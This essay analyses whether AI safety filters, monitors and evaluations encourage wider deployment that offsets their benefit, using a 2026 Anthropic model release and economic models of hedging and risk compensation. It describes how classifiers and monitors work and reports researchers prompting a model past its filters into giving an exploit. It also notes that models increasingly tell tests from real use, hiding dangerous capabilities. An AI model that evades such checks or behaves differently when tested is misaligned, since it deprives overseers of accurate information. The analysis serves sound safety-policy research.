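# Do AI safety tools lead developers to deploy more and raise total risk?

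## The question and its terms

AI safety tools are the monitors, classifiers and evaluations that developers use to detect, block or measure harmful behaviour by an AI system. A good tool makes each use of the system less dangerous, but it may also make the developer more willing to release a powerful model, open it to more people, or let it act with fewer checks. Such a response would offset some of the reduction in risk, and if it were large enough, total risk could rise.

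A release in 2026 shows how this might happen. In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had filters that reliably prevented misuse. SC Media reported that Anthropic later announced 150 more organisations for the restricted programme. About a week after that announcement, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for any paying customer, less than three months after the restricted release (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic's launch announcement called the new filters "robust enough for a general release". The filters send risky requests, such as those about cybersecurity or biology, to an older and weaker model,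 and are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Whether the filters reduced total risk depends on what would have happened without them. Anthropic was not going to give the public an unfiltered model, so the fact that a filtered public release is safer than an unfiltered one does not settle the question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) explains that a very broad biology filter let the company open the model while research on a finer one continued. Holding the model back would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". For that period, the fair comparison is between a filtered model available to the public and an unfiltered one available to a few chosen organisations. The launch announcement discusses at length how well the filters resist attack but does not estimate total harm under either arrangement.

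### What the tools do

A classifier is a small AI system that runs alongside the main model and sorts requests or answers into allowed and forbidden. When it detects a forbidden one, it stops the answer or, as with Fable 5, sends the request elsewhere. SC Media reports that a probe first screens Fable 5's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing a request) for signs of misuse, and that a classifier then makes the final decision on whatever the probe flagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates filters of this kind as very effective against accidents and misuse, though some attacks still get through.

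A monitor inspects a system while it runs. It may scan users' conversations for signs of malicious use, or an AI agent's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan. To stop the harm, a person or an automatic rule has to act on the monitor's alarm by closing the account or halting the agent. An alarm that comes after the damage can only help prevent later harm. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its Mythos-class models partly to detect attacks that show up only across many requests.

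An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how easily someone can get round its safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeats all its safeguards, and found none. This result was useful but did not make the model safer. An evaluation reduces harm only if someone changes something because of the result, such as by repairing the filter or delaying the release.

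A classifier changes both the actual danger of each use and the developer's beliefs about it, while an evaluation changes only the beliefs. An alarming result can make the developer more careful, but a reassuring one can lead to a wider release without making each use any safer. Reassuring results have also become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed.

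### Four links that can each fail

The claim that safety tools raise total risk is a chain, and it breaks if any one of these statements is false:

1. The tool lowers perceived risk.
2. The developer's decision depends on perceived risk.
3. The developer expands use.
4. The expansion outweighs the gain in safety.

Perceived risk is the chance and size of harm that the decision-maker believes a deployment carries, which may differ from the actual risk. A safety tool can fail to lower perceived risk, most obviously when an evaluation finds a danger that nobody had suspected. A tool can also lower it too far. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this a "false sense of security" in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. One of their examples is a developer who believes that the protections against misuse are sufficient until malicious users find an unexpected way round them.

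Something similar happened after the Fable 5 launch. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Amazon researchers prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, providing an exploit. The US government imposed export controls, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and the government lifted the controls 19 days later. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, by the company's account, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It is open to dispute how wrong the first judgement was, since Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no cyber capability unique to Mythos-level models. At the least, the company and the government perceived different risks with the same filters in place.

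Perceived risk affects deployment only if the developer's decision depends on it. If Anthropic's own account is right, its decision on Fable 5 did. The same dependence can also hold a model back, and Anthropic has paused releases on safety grounds. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects to the way developers make such decisions, because the same company chooses which risks count, decides how much of each is too much, and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Under that arrangement, the decision depends mostly on the developer's own perception of risk. But a company might have released the model anyway, because a rival was about to or because it saw little danger. Such a company has no caution to relax, so a better filter would reduce risk without leading it to deploy more.

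Expanding use means increasing its scale, which means the number of deployments, users and tasks, and the permissions the system has. A deployment puts an AI system to use in one setting, such as a product, a client firm's workflow or an agent's task. Scale can grow without new users. When Anthropic refined its biology filter in August, about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to a weaker model in its tests, so existing customers could ask Fable 5 many more medical and educational questions. Most of those questions were presumably harmless, and more use need not mean more dangerous use. Factors unrelated to safety can also limit expansion. At launch, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had the capacity to keep it there, which a better filter would not have provided.

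Aggregate risk means both the total expected harm from all deployments and the chance of a disaster that strikes many at once. If people use a system N times and each use carries an expected harm r, the total expected harm is N × r. A tool that removes a fraction b of the harm lowers the expected harm per use to r × (1 − b), so the total returns to its old level once use has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − b). This factor is called the break-even expansion. It is tenfold for a tool that removes 90% of the harm and a hundredfold for one that removes 99%.

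Those figures depend on the new uses resembling the old ones. Fable 5's new uses did not, because its earlier users were organisations that defend software, while the public includes people who attack it. The figures also leave out how harms cluster. Idiosyncratic risk affects one firm or deployment independently of the others, as when a client gives its agent access to the wrong database. Common risk affects many at once from one cause, such as a jailbreak that works on every copy of a model. A filter that catches most everyday misuse does not protect against a flaw in the filter itself, and wider use exposes more firms to that flaw.

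Safety tools can also make the worst outcome more severe. *AI Safety* (2024) compares some safety measures to a climber's chalk, which lets her get higher before she falls, and a fall from that height kills her. The comparison depends mainly on the assumptions that she will eventually fall and that the chalk only delays it. The argument does not apply to a tool that prevents the failure altogether.

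### Risk compensation and three ideas close to it

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. The economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules made the idea famous. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites research that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey with more aggressive play, although an association alone cannot show that the helmets caused the aggression. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly suggests that operators may respond to seatbelts by returning to the level of risk they already tolerate. This full return is the strong version of the idea, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde named risk homeostasis in 1982. Risk compensation can also be partial, so that people take more risk but remain safer than they were before the measure.

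The people in these examples need not be careless about others. The hockey player, for instance, risks injury to himself. Moral hazard, by contrast, means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss, as when a driver with full theft insurance stops locking the car. The insurance does not make the car harder to steal, so the driver is not responding to a safety measure. In AI, the concern is that developers do not pay for all the damage their systems might do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that such developers may have an incentive to shift spending from safety to performance in order to be first with a new technology.

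Crowding out happens when outside safety work replaces the developer's own. Suppose a government pays a laboratory to test whether a new model can help people make biological weapons, and the developer then moves its own biology testers to product work. The public has paid for testing but got little more of it than it would have had anyway. Guest and colleagues raise this possibility for publicly funded research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Unlike risk compensation, crowding out could occur with no change in what the company releases, so the evidence for it would be in the developer's safety staff and budget.

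In corporate finance, risk-shifting means taking risks at creditors' expense, which owners with limited liability may do. Suppose a firm has assets of $100 million and debts of $90 million. Its net worth is $10 million, and its leverage, defined as assets divided by net worth, is 10. The owners can keep the assets safe or invest them in a project that is equally likely to leave the firm with $130 million or $50 million. The project's expected value is $90 million, so it loses $10 million on average. The owners should still prefer it, because after paying the debt they would have either $40 million or nothing, an average of $20 million, compared with the $10 million they have now. The creditors' expected repayment would drop from $90 million to $70 million.

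This is moral hazard in a particular legal form, and it requires debt. Leverage also matters when nobody is exploiting a creditor. A result in macroeconomics shows that hedging idiosyncratic risks can lead financial firms to borrow more and make the whole system less stable. AI developers may respond similarly to safety tools, but how much they borrow is a separate question from how widely they deploy.

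### Whether more risk is worse

Whether total risk rises is a separate question from whether that is bad, because wider use increases benefits as well as harms. Anthropic reports, for example, that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. A society might reasonably accept somewhat more risk for enough medical benefit, as it does with most technologies it uses heavily, but an irreversible disaster is hard to weigh against ordinary gains.

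The developer decides whether to release a system, but other people bear much of the risk. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" between low and high levels of safety, in which releasing a system benefits the developer but harms society. Suppose a release is worth 10 to the developer and 5 to everyone else, and the developer bears a fifth of any harm. If the expected harm is 60, the developer's share is 12, which is more than it would gain, so it doesn't release the system. If a safety tool then cuts the expected harm to 20, the developer's share falls to 4 and it releases the system, but society as a whole gains 15 and loses 20. A more accurate evaluation would not help here, because the developer has not misjudged the risk.

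If a better tool cut the expected harm to 5, the developer would still release the system, and society would gain 10 on net, even though it would bear more risk than when the system was not released.

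## How hedging can make a financial system less stable

Hedging means arranging in advance for a gain that will offset a possible loss, as insurance does. In *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014) used a model to show that hedging can lead to more borrowing and more frequent crises, even when everyone understands the risks and the insurance always pays out. The danger comes from losses that hit all financial firms at once, because firms cannot insure one another against such losses.

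### Experts, households and the buffer

The model has two groups of people, experts and households, and the experts manage capital better. In the main numerical example, a unit of capital produces 0.11 units of output for an expert and 0.07 for a household. Experts therefore borrow from households to buy more capital than they could afford alone. They cannot sell shares to households, because a manager who did not bear the losses might divert the capital to himself. Every loss therefore comes out of the experts' own net worth, and an expert who has none left must sell everything and stop operating.

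Random shocks make all capital more or less productive at the same time. This is the model's common risk, and its size is called exogenous risk because the shocks come from outside the financial system. The experts' net worth is their buffer against these shocks. The state of the economy depends on a single number, the experts' wealth share, which is their total net worth divided by the value of all capital. As long as the experts own all the capital, their leverage is one divided by this share, so a share of 0.25 means a leverage of 4.

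Experts are impatient. They discount the future at 6% and can borrow at 5%, so they would rather spend their wealth now and finance more of their capital with debt than keep a buffer. After losses, capital earns high returns and experts reinvest their profits. Once their wealth share recovers to a certain level, another crisis seems unlikely enough for them to start spending again. That level is the steady state, and it determines how much leverage the system has in good times.

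Suppose the experts have a leverage of 4 and a shock destroys 1% of all capital. Their debts stay the same, so their net worth falls by about 4%. Near the steady state, they can make up for this by spending less for a while. If earlier losses have already stopped their spending, they have to sell capital to reduce their risk. When losses are large enough, they sell to households, who pay less because they get less out of the capital. The lower price also reduces the value of the capital the experts still hold, so their net worth falls again and they sell more. If each round of losses is φ times as large as the one before, the total loss is 1/(1 − φ) times the first. For example, if φ is one half, the total loss is twice the first.

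Brunnermeier and Sannikov call the price swings from this loop "endogenous risk." This risk is absent at the steady state but large in a crisis, when households buy capital only at a steep discount because nobody knows whether prices will recover or fall further. In their main example, the economy spends most of its time either in calm conditions or in a long slump, when households own much of the capital and the experts have too little net worth to buy it back.

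### How insurance raises leverage

So far every shock has been common to all experts. Brunnermeier and Sannikov then add idiosyncratic risk from accidents that destroy some or all of one expert's capital. These accidents strike experts independently and average out across the economy, but a single one can bankrupt an expert who has borrowed heavily. The lenders then have to pay for an investigation to check that the expert did not steal the capital, and they recover this cost by charging more interest. The higher an expert's leverage, the smaller the accident that would bankrupt him, so the extra interest rises with leverage.

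In the numerical example, the extra cost is ξ(x − 1) for every dollar borrowed, where x is leverage and ξ measures how costly the investigations are. With ξ at 0.01, an expert with leverage of 2 pays one extra percentage point of interest, and an expert with leverage of 3 pays two.

The effect on leverage is easy to work out if there is no common risk. Let capital earn a return R. An expert with one dollar of net worth owns x dollars of capital and owes x − 1 dollars, so he earns

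xR − (x − 1)(0.05 + ξ(x − 1)).

An expert does best by borrowing until R = 0.05 + 2ξ(x − 1). Substituting this into the first expression gives a return on net worth of 0.05 + ξ(x² − 1). Experts build up net worth until this return falls to their own discount rate of 6%. With ξ = 0.01, that happens when x² = 2, so leverage settles at about 1.41 and the wealth share at about 0.707.

If the experts can observe one another's accidents, they can insure against them. Because the accidents are independent, the group can absorb them without bearing extra risk, and insurance costs no more than the average loss. Every expert therefore insures fully. Accidents no longer cause bankruptcies, lenders have nothing to investigate, and the extra interest disappears. Proposition V.1 in the paper states that the economy then behaves exactly as it would without idiosyncratic accidents. The experts may also trade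 insurance against common shocks, but this changes nothing, since the experts as a group still bear the whole loss.

Without the extra interest, experts keep much smaller buffers. The table gives the steady-state wealth shares Brunnermeier and Sannikov computed and the leverage each implies.

| Exogenous (common) risk | Wealth share with borrowing cost (ξ = 0.01) | Leverage | Wealth share without borrowing cost | Leverage |
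|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7135 | 1.4 | 0.4678 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 0.7086 | 1.4 | 0.3291 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.7072 | 1.4 | 0.1569 | 6.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.7071 | 1.4 | 0.0994 | 10.1 |

At 1% exogenous risk, insurance raises the experts' leverage from about 1.4 to 6.4. This reduces the fall in the value of capital needed to wipe out their net worth from 71% to 16%. The common shocks are no larger, but each one takes more than four times as large a share of the experts' net worth, even before any forced sales.

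The size of this jump depends on the example, which uses a borrowing cost chosen to illustrate the mechanism, not estimated from bank data. Insurance against idiosyncratic risk raises leverage much less when the remaining common risk is high. At 10%, for example, fear of common shocks is enough to make experts cautious, and leverage rises only to 2.1.

*Risk-Sharing and the Creation of Systemic Risk* (2020) gives a simpler example, without debt or falling prices. Two banks each have one dollar, which they can keep in cash or invest in a risky project of their own. Each project may later need a second payment as large as the first, and returns nothing without it. A bank on its own invests half its dollar and keeps half in reserve, so its project never fails. If the banks agree to help each other, each invests two thirds and keeps one third. Their combined reserves are just enough for one project's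 second payment, so if both projects need one, both fail.

The banks may still be right to make this agreement. Suppose a successful project returns 1.3 times the original investment, and each project independently has a 20% chance of needing a second payment. Sharing the risk raises each bank's expected payoff from $1.05 to about $1.06, but it also raises the chance that both projects fail from zero to 4%. When each bank kept a reserve for its own project, both projects could survive even if both needed a second payment. Under the agreement the banks keep smaller reserves, which can't cover two second payments.

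### The volatility paradox

Brunnermeier and Sannikov also found that crises do not disappear as common shocks become smaller, even when exogenous risk approaches zero. They call this the volatility paradox. It is a separate result, because insurance against idiosyncratic accidents leaves common shocks unchanged.

In their main example, they reduced exogenous risk from 10% to 0.1%, but peak endogenous risk, the worst volatility that the financial system itself creates, fell only from 6.64% to 6.33%. Experts kept smaller buffers in the calmer conditions, so a smaller shock was enough to start a round of forced sales. The severity of those sales depends mainly on how far the price of capital can fall when households have to buy it, which has little to do with the size of the original shock. In the model, making households worse at managing capital raised peak endogenous risk significantly.

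When exogenous risk falls a hundredfold, crises still occur, but the economy spends less time in them. The share of time in crisis states, where households hold some of the capital, falls from 14.16% to 3.14%, a factor of about four and a half. The share of time in which households hold more than half of the capital falls from 6.74% to 0.31%. The fall in crisis time is disappointing given how much exogenous risk was reduced, but the economy is still better off by this measure.

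Other measures do get worse. The economy's expected time from the steady state to a crisis falls from 24.2 to 3.1 years, if the model's interest rates are annual. Crises come sooner but take up less time in total, so they must be shorter on average. In a variant of the model where both groups dislike risk, peak endogenous risk also rises when exogenous risk falls from 10% to 5%. The paradox therefore supports the claim that people offset part of a reduction in risk, but it doesn't prove that less risky conditions bring more time in crisis.

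### Whether the extra leverage does harm

In this model, insurance saves the cost of investigating bankruptcies and raises asset prices and investment, which the extra interest had held down. Brunnermeier and Sannikov write that it may still reduce welfare if crises hurt people outside the financial sector, such as workers who lose their jobs. They add that financial innovations like this always raise welfare if regulation leads the experts to keep adequate buffers.

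Such regulation is hard to design. In the paper's numerical experiments, crude limits on leverage often reduced welfare because they left households holding more capital and depressed prices and investment. Limits on dividends did slightly better if they were mild. They made crises less frequent but more severe, since prices had further to fall.

Leverage limits can also contribute to instability. In *The Risk of Risk-Sharing*, Khorrami (2019) studied lenders who become better at spreading their borrowers' idiosyncratic risks. Competition lowers the interest that borrowers pay, so the lenders earn less and gradually have to borrow more to finance the same loans. When they reach their leverage limit, they must sell loans to less qualified investors, and credit becomes expensive throughout the economy. Each lender ignores its own contribution to this outcome. Khorrami notes that without the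 limit, efficiency improves as the lenders' risks fall. He compares the extra risk-taking to the Peltzman effect in car safety. His model of the American housing boom produced no financial crisis when he left out the improvement in risk-spreading.

Whether people see the common risk correctly may matter even more. *A Model of Shadow Banking* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2013) also found that banks which pool their loans borrow more and become more exposed to common risk. If everyone correctly anticipates the worst case, the banks borrow only what they could repay in that case. The system is very stable, and the extra lending makes people better off. If investors and banks overlook the worst case, the banks issue too much supposedly safe debt and fail together when it comes. Crises in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model do not require such a mistake. Hedging increases leverage in both models,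 but the models differ on whether well-informed firms would borrow enough to cause crises.

Researchers also dispute the assumption that experts cannot pass common risk on to households. Di Tella (2017), in *Uncertainty Shocks and Balance Sheet Recessions*, showed that in standard models with productivity shocks, slumps caused by weak balance sheets disappear if contracts can depend on the state of the whole economy. Experts could then promise smaller repayments in bad times, and their leverage would no longer determine how much common risk they bear. Explaining a crisis therefore requires explaining why financial firms do not protect themselves in this way.

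Bocola and Lorenzoni (2023), in *Risk-Sharing Externalities*, offer an explanation. Workers lose income in a financial crisis, so they demand a high price for insuring firms against one. Firms find the insurance too expensive and remain exposed, which makes workers' incomes riskier and raises the price further. A uniform tax on debt reduces leverage but does little to help, because firms mostly cut the debt they would have repaid in good times, and their exposure to bad times hardly changes. Leverage is therefore an imperfect measure of risk, even in finance.

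An economy without hedging is not necessarily safe either. Iachan, Silva and Zi (2020), in *Under-Diversification and Idiosyncratic Risk Externalities*, studied an economy in which people cannot fully spread idiosyncratic risk and this risk grows in bad times. Firms in that economy invest too little overall but still take too much common risk, because they ignore how their investments affect the risk that others bear. Khorrami and Mendo (2024), in *Rational Sentiments and Financial Frictions*, found that in popular models of imperfect risk-sharing, beliefs about volatility can be self-fulfilling and cause sudden crises, however wealth is distributed. If so, large buffers are less reassuring than Brunnermeier and Sannikov's account suggests.

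### Banks and AI developers compared

Some parts of the banking model have close counterparts in AI, and others have none.

| In the banking model | With AI developers | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Experts decide how much capital to buy | Developers and their clients decide how widely to deploy | Close |
| Accidents strike experts independently | An agent deletes one client's files | Close |
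| A shock strikes all capital | A flaw appears in a model that many firms use | Close |
| Experts insure one another | Developers use safety tools | Loose: insurance moves a loss, while a working tool prevents it |
| Lenders charge extra interest because of accidents | Ordinary failures lead to complaints, refunds and repairs | Partial: developers may not pay the full cost |
| Net worth absorbs losses | Reviewers, ways to undo actions and limits on permissions contain harm | Partial: each works only for some harms |
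| Debt grows as experts buy more capital for the same net worth | Wider use does not by itself create debt | None |
| Forced sales lower the price of everyone's capital | No exact counterpart | None |

The most important difference between insurance and a safety tool is that a safety tool can prevent a loss, while insurance only spreads it. When an accident destroys an insured expert's capital, the other experts share the loss. A filter prevents the loss when it stops an attacker who has no other way to proceed. Hedging does not reduce the damage that shocks do to each unit of capital. A working safeguard does reduce the harm per use, so expected harm rises only if use grows by more than enough to offset this reduction. In this respect, the hedging result makes safety tools look worse than they are. A tool that also reduced common failures would be more like a fall in exogenous risk, after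 which crises in the model still occurred but took up less time.

The analogy is weaker still because AI deployment has no equivalent of debt and forced sales. If an agent fails at one company, other companies do not have to sell their agents at a loss, which would cause more failures. AI failures may spread in other ways, but the multiplier 1/(1 − φ) does not apply to them. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats leverage and liquidity shocks as a clear precedent from finance, but argues that AI needs a broader theory of complex systems and cascading failures.

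The two-bank example shows that hedging can be harmful even without debt or forced sales. Firms need only hold a reserve that protects against both independent and common failures, and hold it mainly because of the independent ones. Whether AI developers have such a reserve is less clear. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that nothing in AI corresponds to bank capital. A dollar of capital can absorb a dollar of loss from any source, but the harms an AI agent causes have no common unit. In a single session, an agent may leak data, misdirect a payment and break a regulation. The measures that contain these harms are not interchangeable either. Spare reviewers, for example, cannot replace the ability to reverse a transaction. Some harms are also irreversible, such as the leaking of secret data, and Nagaraj and Lee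 conclude that only prevention works against them because no reserve can undo them.

If that is right, Brunnermeier and Sannikov's condition that buffers be adequate is hard to apply to AI. A bank regulator can compare a bank's net worth with its assets, but an AI regulator would need a different standard for each kind of harm and would have no buffer to require for irreversible harm.

Human reviewers can still serve partly as a buffer. *Risk-Sharing and the Creation of Systemic Risk* extends its argument to any organisation that uses the same resources for routine tasks and rare emergencies. Once better technology handles the routine tasks, those resources may not be worth keeping for emergencies alone. Suppose a firm employs twenty people to correct the unrelated mistakes of a hundred AI agents. It then buys a monitor that catches nearly all of these mistakes, dismisses eighteen of the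 reviewers and expands to a thousand agents. On an ordinary day, fewer mistakes get through than before. But if an update to the underlying model makes all the agents misbehave in a way the monitor does not recognise, two people have to deal with a thousand failing agents, instead of twenty people dealing with a hundred.

A tool that stops independent failures but leaves shared ones is the closest match to insurance among banks. The cost of ordinary failures corresponds to the extra interest. A firm that has to apologise, pay refunds and repair the damage after every mistake has a reason to run fewer agents or give them fewer permissions, and the tool removes that reason. As Nagaraj and Lee show, adding more agents does not dilute the remaining risk if they all share one model.

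*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) raises a similar concern about systems that automatically undo an agent's mistakes. If recovery is cheap, developers may be tempted to let agents guess, act and fail more often, while others pay for the computing and bear the wider risks. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not measure how developers respond.

Whether a safety tool leads developers to deploy more depends largely on whether ordinary failures were already restraining them. In the banking model, lenders pass the whole cost of accidents on to the experts, so the experts borrow less. A developer that never paid for the harm its systems did to others has no new reason to expand when a tool prevents that harm, but one that lost clients over every mistake might expand a great deal, unless it also feared a shared failure. In the model, the experts' fear of such a failure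 kept leverage down to 2.1 when exogenous risk was 10%. AI developers may also have non-financial reasons to fear a disaster.

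## When a safer system carries more total risk

Suppose people use an AI system a million times a year and one use in 10,000 causes harm, for a total of 100 harms a year. The developer then adds a filter that cuts the rate to one in 100,000. If use stays the same, the system causes 10 harms a year. If use grows to 5 million, it causes 50, half as many as before the filter. If use grows to 20 million, it causes 200, twice as many as before. Total harm rises above the original level only if use grows more than tenfold, past 10 million.

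Only growth in use that the filter causes counts against it. Use may also grow for other reasons, such as lower prices. If use would have reached 15 million without the filter, there would have been 1,500 harms, so 200 harms at 20 million uses would be a great improvement. A simple before-and-after count would not show that improvement.

Economists measure such a response by its elasticity, which here is the percentage by which use grows when harm per use falls by 1%. Total harm rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. With a constant elasticity e, a tenfold fall in harm per use multiplies use by 10^e and total harm by 10^(e − 1). Growth to 5 million uses therefore implies an elasticity of about 0.7, and growth to 20 million implies about 1.3.

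For a disaster that needs to happen only once, the chance that it happens at least once matters more than the expected number of times. If each of N uses independently has a probability p of causing the disaster, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million uses and a p of one in 10 million, it is about 9.5%. A filter that makes p ten times smaller lowers it to about 1% if use stays at a million. With the filter, the chance is 4.9% at 5 million uses and 18% at 20 million. It returns to 9.5% at 10 million, so the break-even expansion is tenfold here too. The formula does not hold if all the uses share a flaw, because then they may all fail together.

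Total risk can grow with time and capability as well as with the number of uses. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the hazard of having a powerful model in the world, which accumulates each month, from the hazard of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. Both kinds of hazard add up. A hazard of 1% a month comes to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. If a tool halves the hazard of each gain in capability, a developer cancels the benefit by increasing capability twice as much. Reaching the same capability sooner does not add to the training hazard, but it leaves less time for safety research. Nobody can yet calculate the break-even point for catastrophic risks because, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

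### A developer that chooses how far to go

Whether growth passes the break-even point depends on what the developer wants. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell modelled the simplest case, a developer that has no rivals and understands the risk correctly.

In his model, a new AI system either causes an existential catastrophe as soon as the developer deploys it or turns out to be safe. Other people first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable the system is, how widely people use it, or both. The probability of survival is

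P = exp(−C/S).

The developer's payoff is C + k if everyone survives and zero if there is a catastrophe. Capability, C, is zero for the most capable system that carries no risk of catastrophe, so k measures how much the developer prefers having only harmless systems to a catastrophe.

The developer chooses C to maximise its expected payoff, exp(−C/S)(C + k). The derivative with respect to C is exp(−C/S)(1 − (C + k)/S), which is zero at

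C = S − k.

If S is smaller than k, no risk is worth taking, and the developer stays at C = 0. If S is larger than k, the probability of survival is exp(−(1 − k/S)). For a positive k, this probability falls as S rises, so more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows the results for k = 1.

| Safety work (S) | Developer's choice (C) | Survival | Survival if C were fixed at 1 | Survival if C cannot exceed 3 |
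|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise survival from 0.61 to 0.78 if the developer kept C at 1. But the developer triples C to 3, so survival falls to 0.47.

This happens because the developer raises C until a little more would lower survival by the same percentage as it would raise the payoff. When S doubles, each extra unit of C lowers survival by half the percentage it did before. The developer therefore keeps raising C until the percentage gain in payoff has also halved, which happens when C + k has doubled from 2 to 4. Since k is still 1, C triples from 1 to 3. If k were zero, C would only double, and survival would stay at exp(−1), or 0.37, however much safety work anyone did.

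Trammell likens safety work to a technology that makes carrots cheaper. A shopper who sees carrots and potatoes as substitutes will then buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. In the model, carrots stand for capability and potatoes for survival, and doubling S halves the survival given up for each unit of capability.

By its own standards, the developer gains from the extra safety work, which raises its expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89. But other people may lose. Someone who benefits from C as much as the developer does, but for whom k is 10, would see her expected payoff fall from 6.67 to 6.14. Her payoff would have been 10 if the developer had stayed with harmless systems.

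### What weakens or reverses the result

Flight shows how making a technology safer can increase total accidents. If aircraft still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. But once aircraft were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the crashes per flight. Trammell attributes this to how little airlines could still gain by taking risks, since even the most reckless flying would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

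The same thing happens in the model if C has an upper limit, which is 3 in the last column of the table. The developer reaches this limit at S = 4, and further safety work then raises survival, to 0.74 at S = 10. Survival doesn't return to its S = 2 level until S = 6, so a moderate amount of safety work can be worse than a little. Trammell considers the sudden turn at the limit unrealistic. He expects concern for safety to always restrain people at least slightly, so that the developer's response to safety work fades gradually.

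A legal cap on C would work like a natural limit. If the cap is instead on hazard, like the monthly ceiling that Gan studies, then as long as it binds, better safety research lets the developer advance faster and doesn't change the monthly hazard. The total hazard over the whole climb can still fall, because a faster developer spends fewer months at the ceiling.

The results also depend on how quickly survival falls as C grows. If k is zero and survival is 1 − C²/S, compensation is again exactly full, and survival stays at two thirds. Trammell writes that his results also hold if survival is S/(C + S), but this is wrong. On that curve, once S exceeds k, the expected payoff keeps rising with C, so the developer raises C as far as it can. If C could not exceed 3, the developer would already be at that limit when S = 2, and doubling S to 4 would raise survival from 0.40 to 0.57.

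The result also reverses when k is negative, meaning that the developer considers life without the risky system worse than a catastrophe. With k = −1, the developer chooses C = S + 1, and safety work raises survival from 0.22 at S = 2 to 0.29 at S = 4. Survival is still far lower than with a more cautious developer.

Developers also need time to train a stronger model or find new customers, and until they do, people get the full benefit of the extra safety. Suppose, unlike in Trammell's model, that C/S is a hazard that builds up over a year. When S doubles from 2 to 4, the yearly hazard first drops from 0.5 to 0.25, then rises to 0.75 once the developer has responded. If the response takes six months, a researcher who checked after three months would find no compensation, yet the first year as a whole is exactly as dangerous as the year before. If the response takes longer, the first year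 is safer. In both cases, every later year is more dangerous than the year before the safety improvement.

Rising wealth could counteract this effect. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that technology can reduce risk indirectly by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In the single-developer model, this greater willingness would mean a higher k. If k rose from 1 to 2 while S rose from 2 to 4, the developer would choose C = 2, and survival would stay at 0.61. But the paper's argument concerns a planner who decides for a whole society, and a company won't necessarily become more careful because the public has become richer.

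Trammell expects compensation to be partial in most cases, mainly because of limits on C and delays. He adds that studies of safety measures have usually found at least some benefit. He expects compensation to be strongest where people would do much more of something if it were less dangerous. For example, a racing driver who goes slightly faster has a much better chance of winning, while an airline pilot gains almost nothing from extra speed. His most extreme example is heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its dangers deter most people from using it. He thinks that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it might eventually become more popular and kill more people.

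Experience from other industries may be a poor guide to AI catastrophes. Drivers and pilots can correct mistaken beliefs about how safe they are because they learn from frequent accidents that most of society survives. An AI developer might not discover such a mistake before an irreversible disaster.

Under the model, the better choice of safety work is work that protects systems developers would release anyway. A filter that works well on today's systems but fails on much stronger ones gives a developer no reason to release the stronger ones. But a method that works equally well at every level of capability makes all systems easier to release, including the stronger ones.

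### When developers misjudge their safety

In Trammell's model, risk compensation occurs even when the developer makes no mistake, though overconfidence lowers survival further. A developer that always overestimates S by a factor of two chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, safety work that raises S from 2 to 4 lowers the probability of survival from 0.22 to 0.17 with this developer, and from 0.61 to 0.47 with one that judges S correctly.

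The response changes much more if the developer misjudges what *additional* safety work achieves. Suppose the developer believes survival is exp(−C/S²), but it is actually exp(−C/S). The developer then chooses C = S² − k. When S doubles from 2 to 4, C rises from 3 to 15 and actual survival falls from 0.22 to 0.02. If the developer instead underrates safety work and believes survival is exp(−C/√S), it chooses C = 1 at S = 4 and C = 3 at S = 16, and actual survival rises from 0.78 to 0.83.

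A safety tool is therefore especially dangerous if its reputation improves faster than its performance. Ideally, nobody would notice safety work, but as Trammell admits, a developer usually has to know about a method to use it. He suggests evaluations as an alternative when a developer underestimates the danger.

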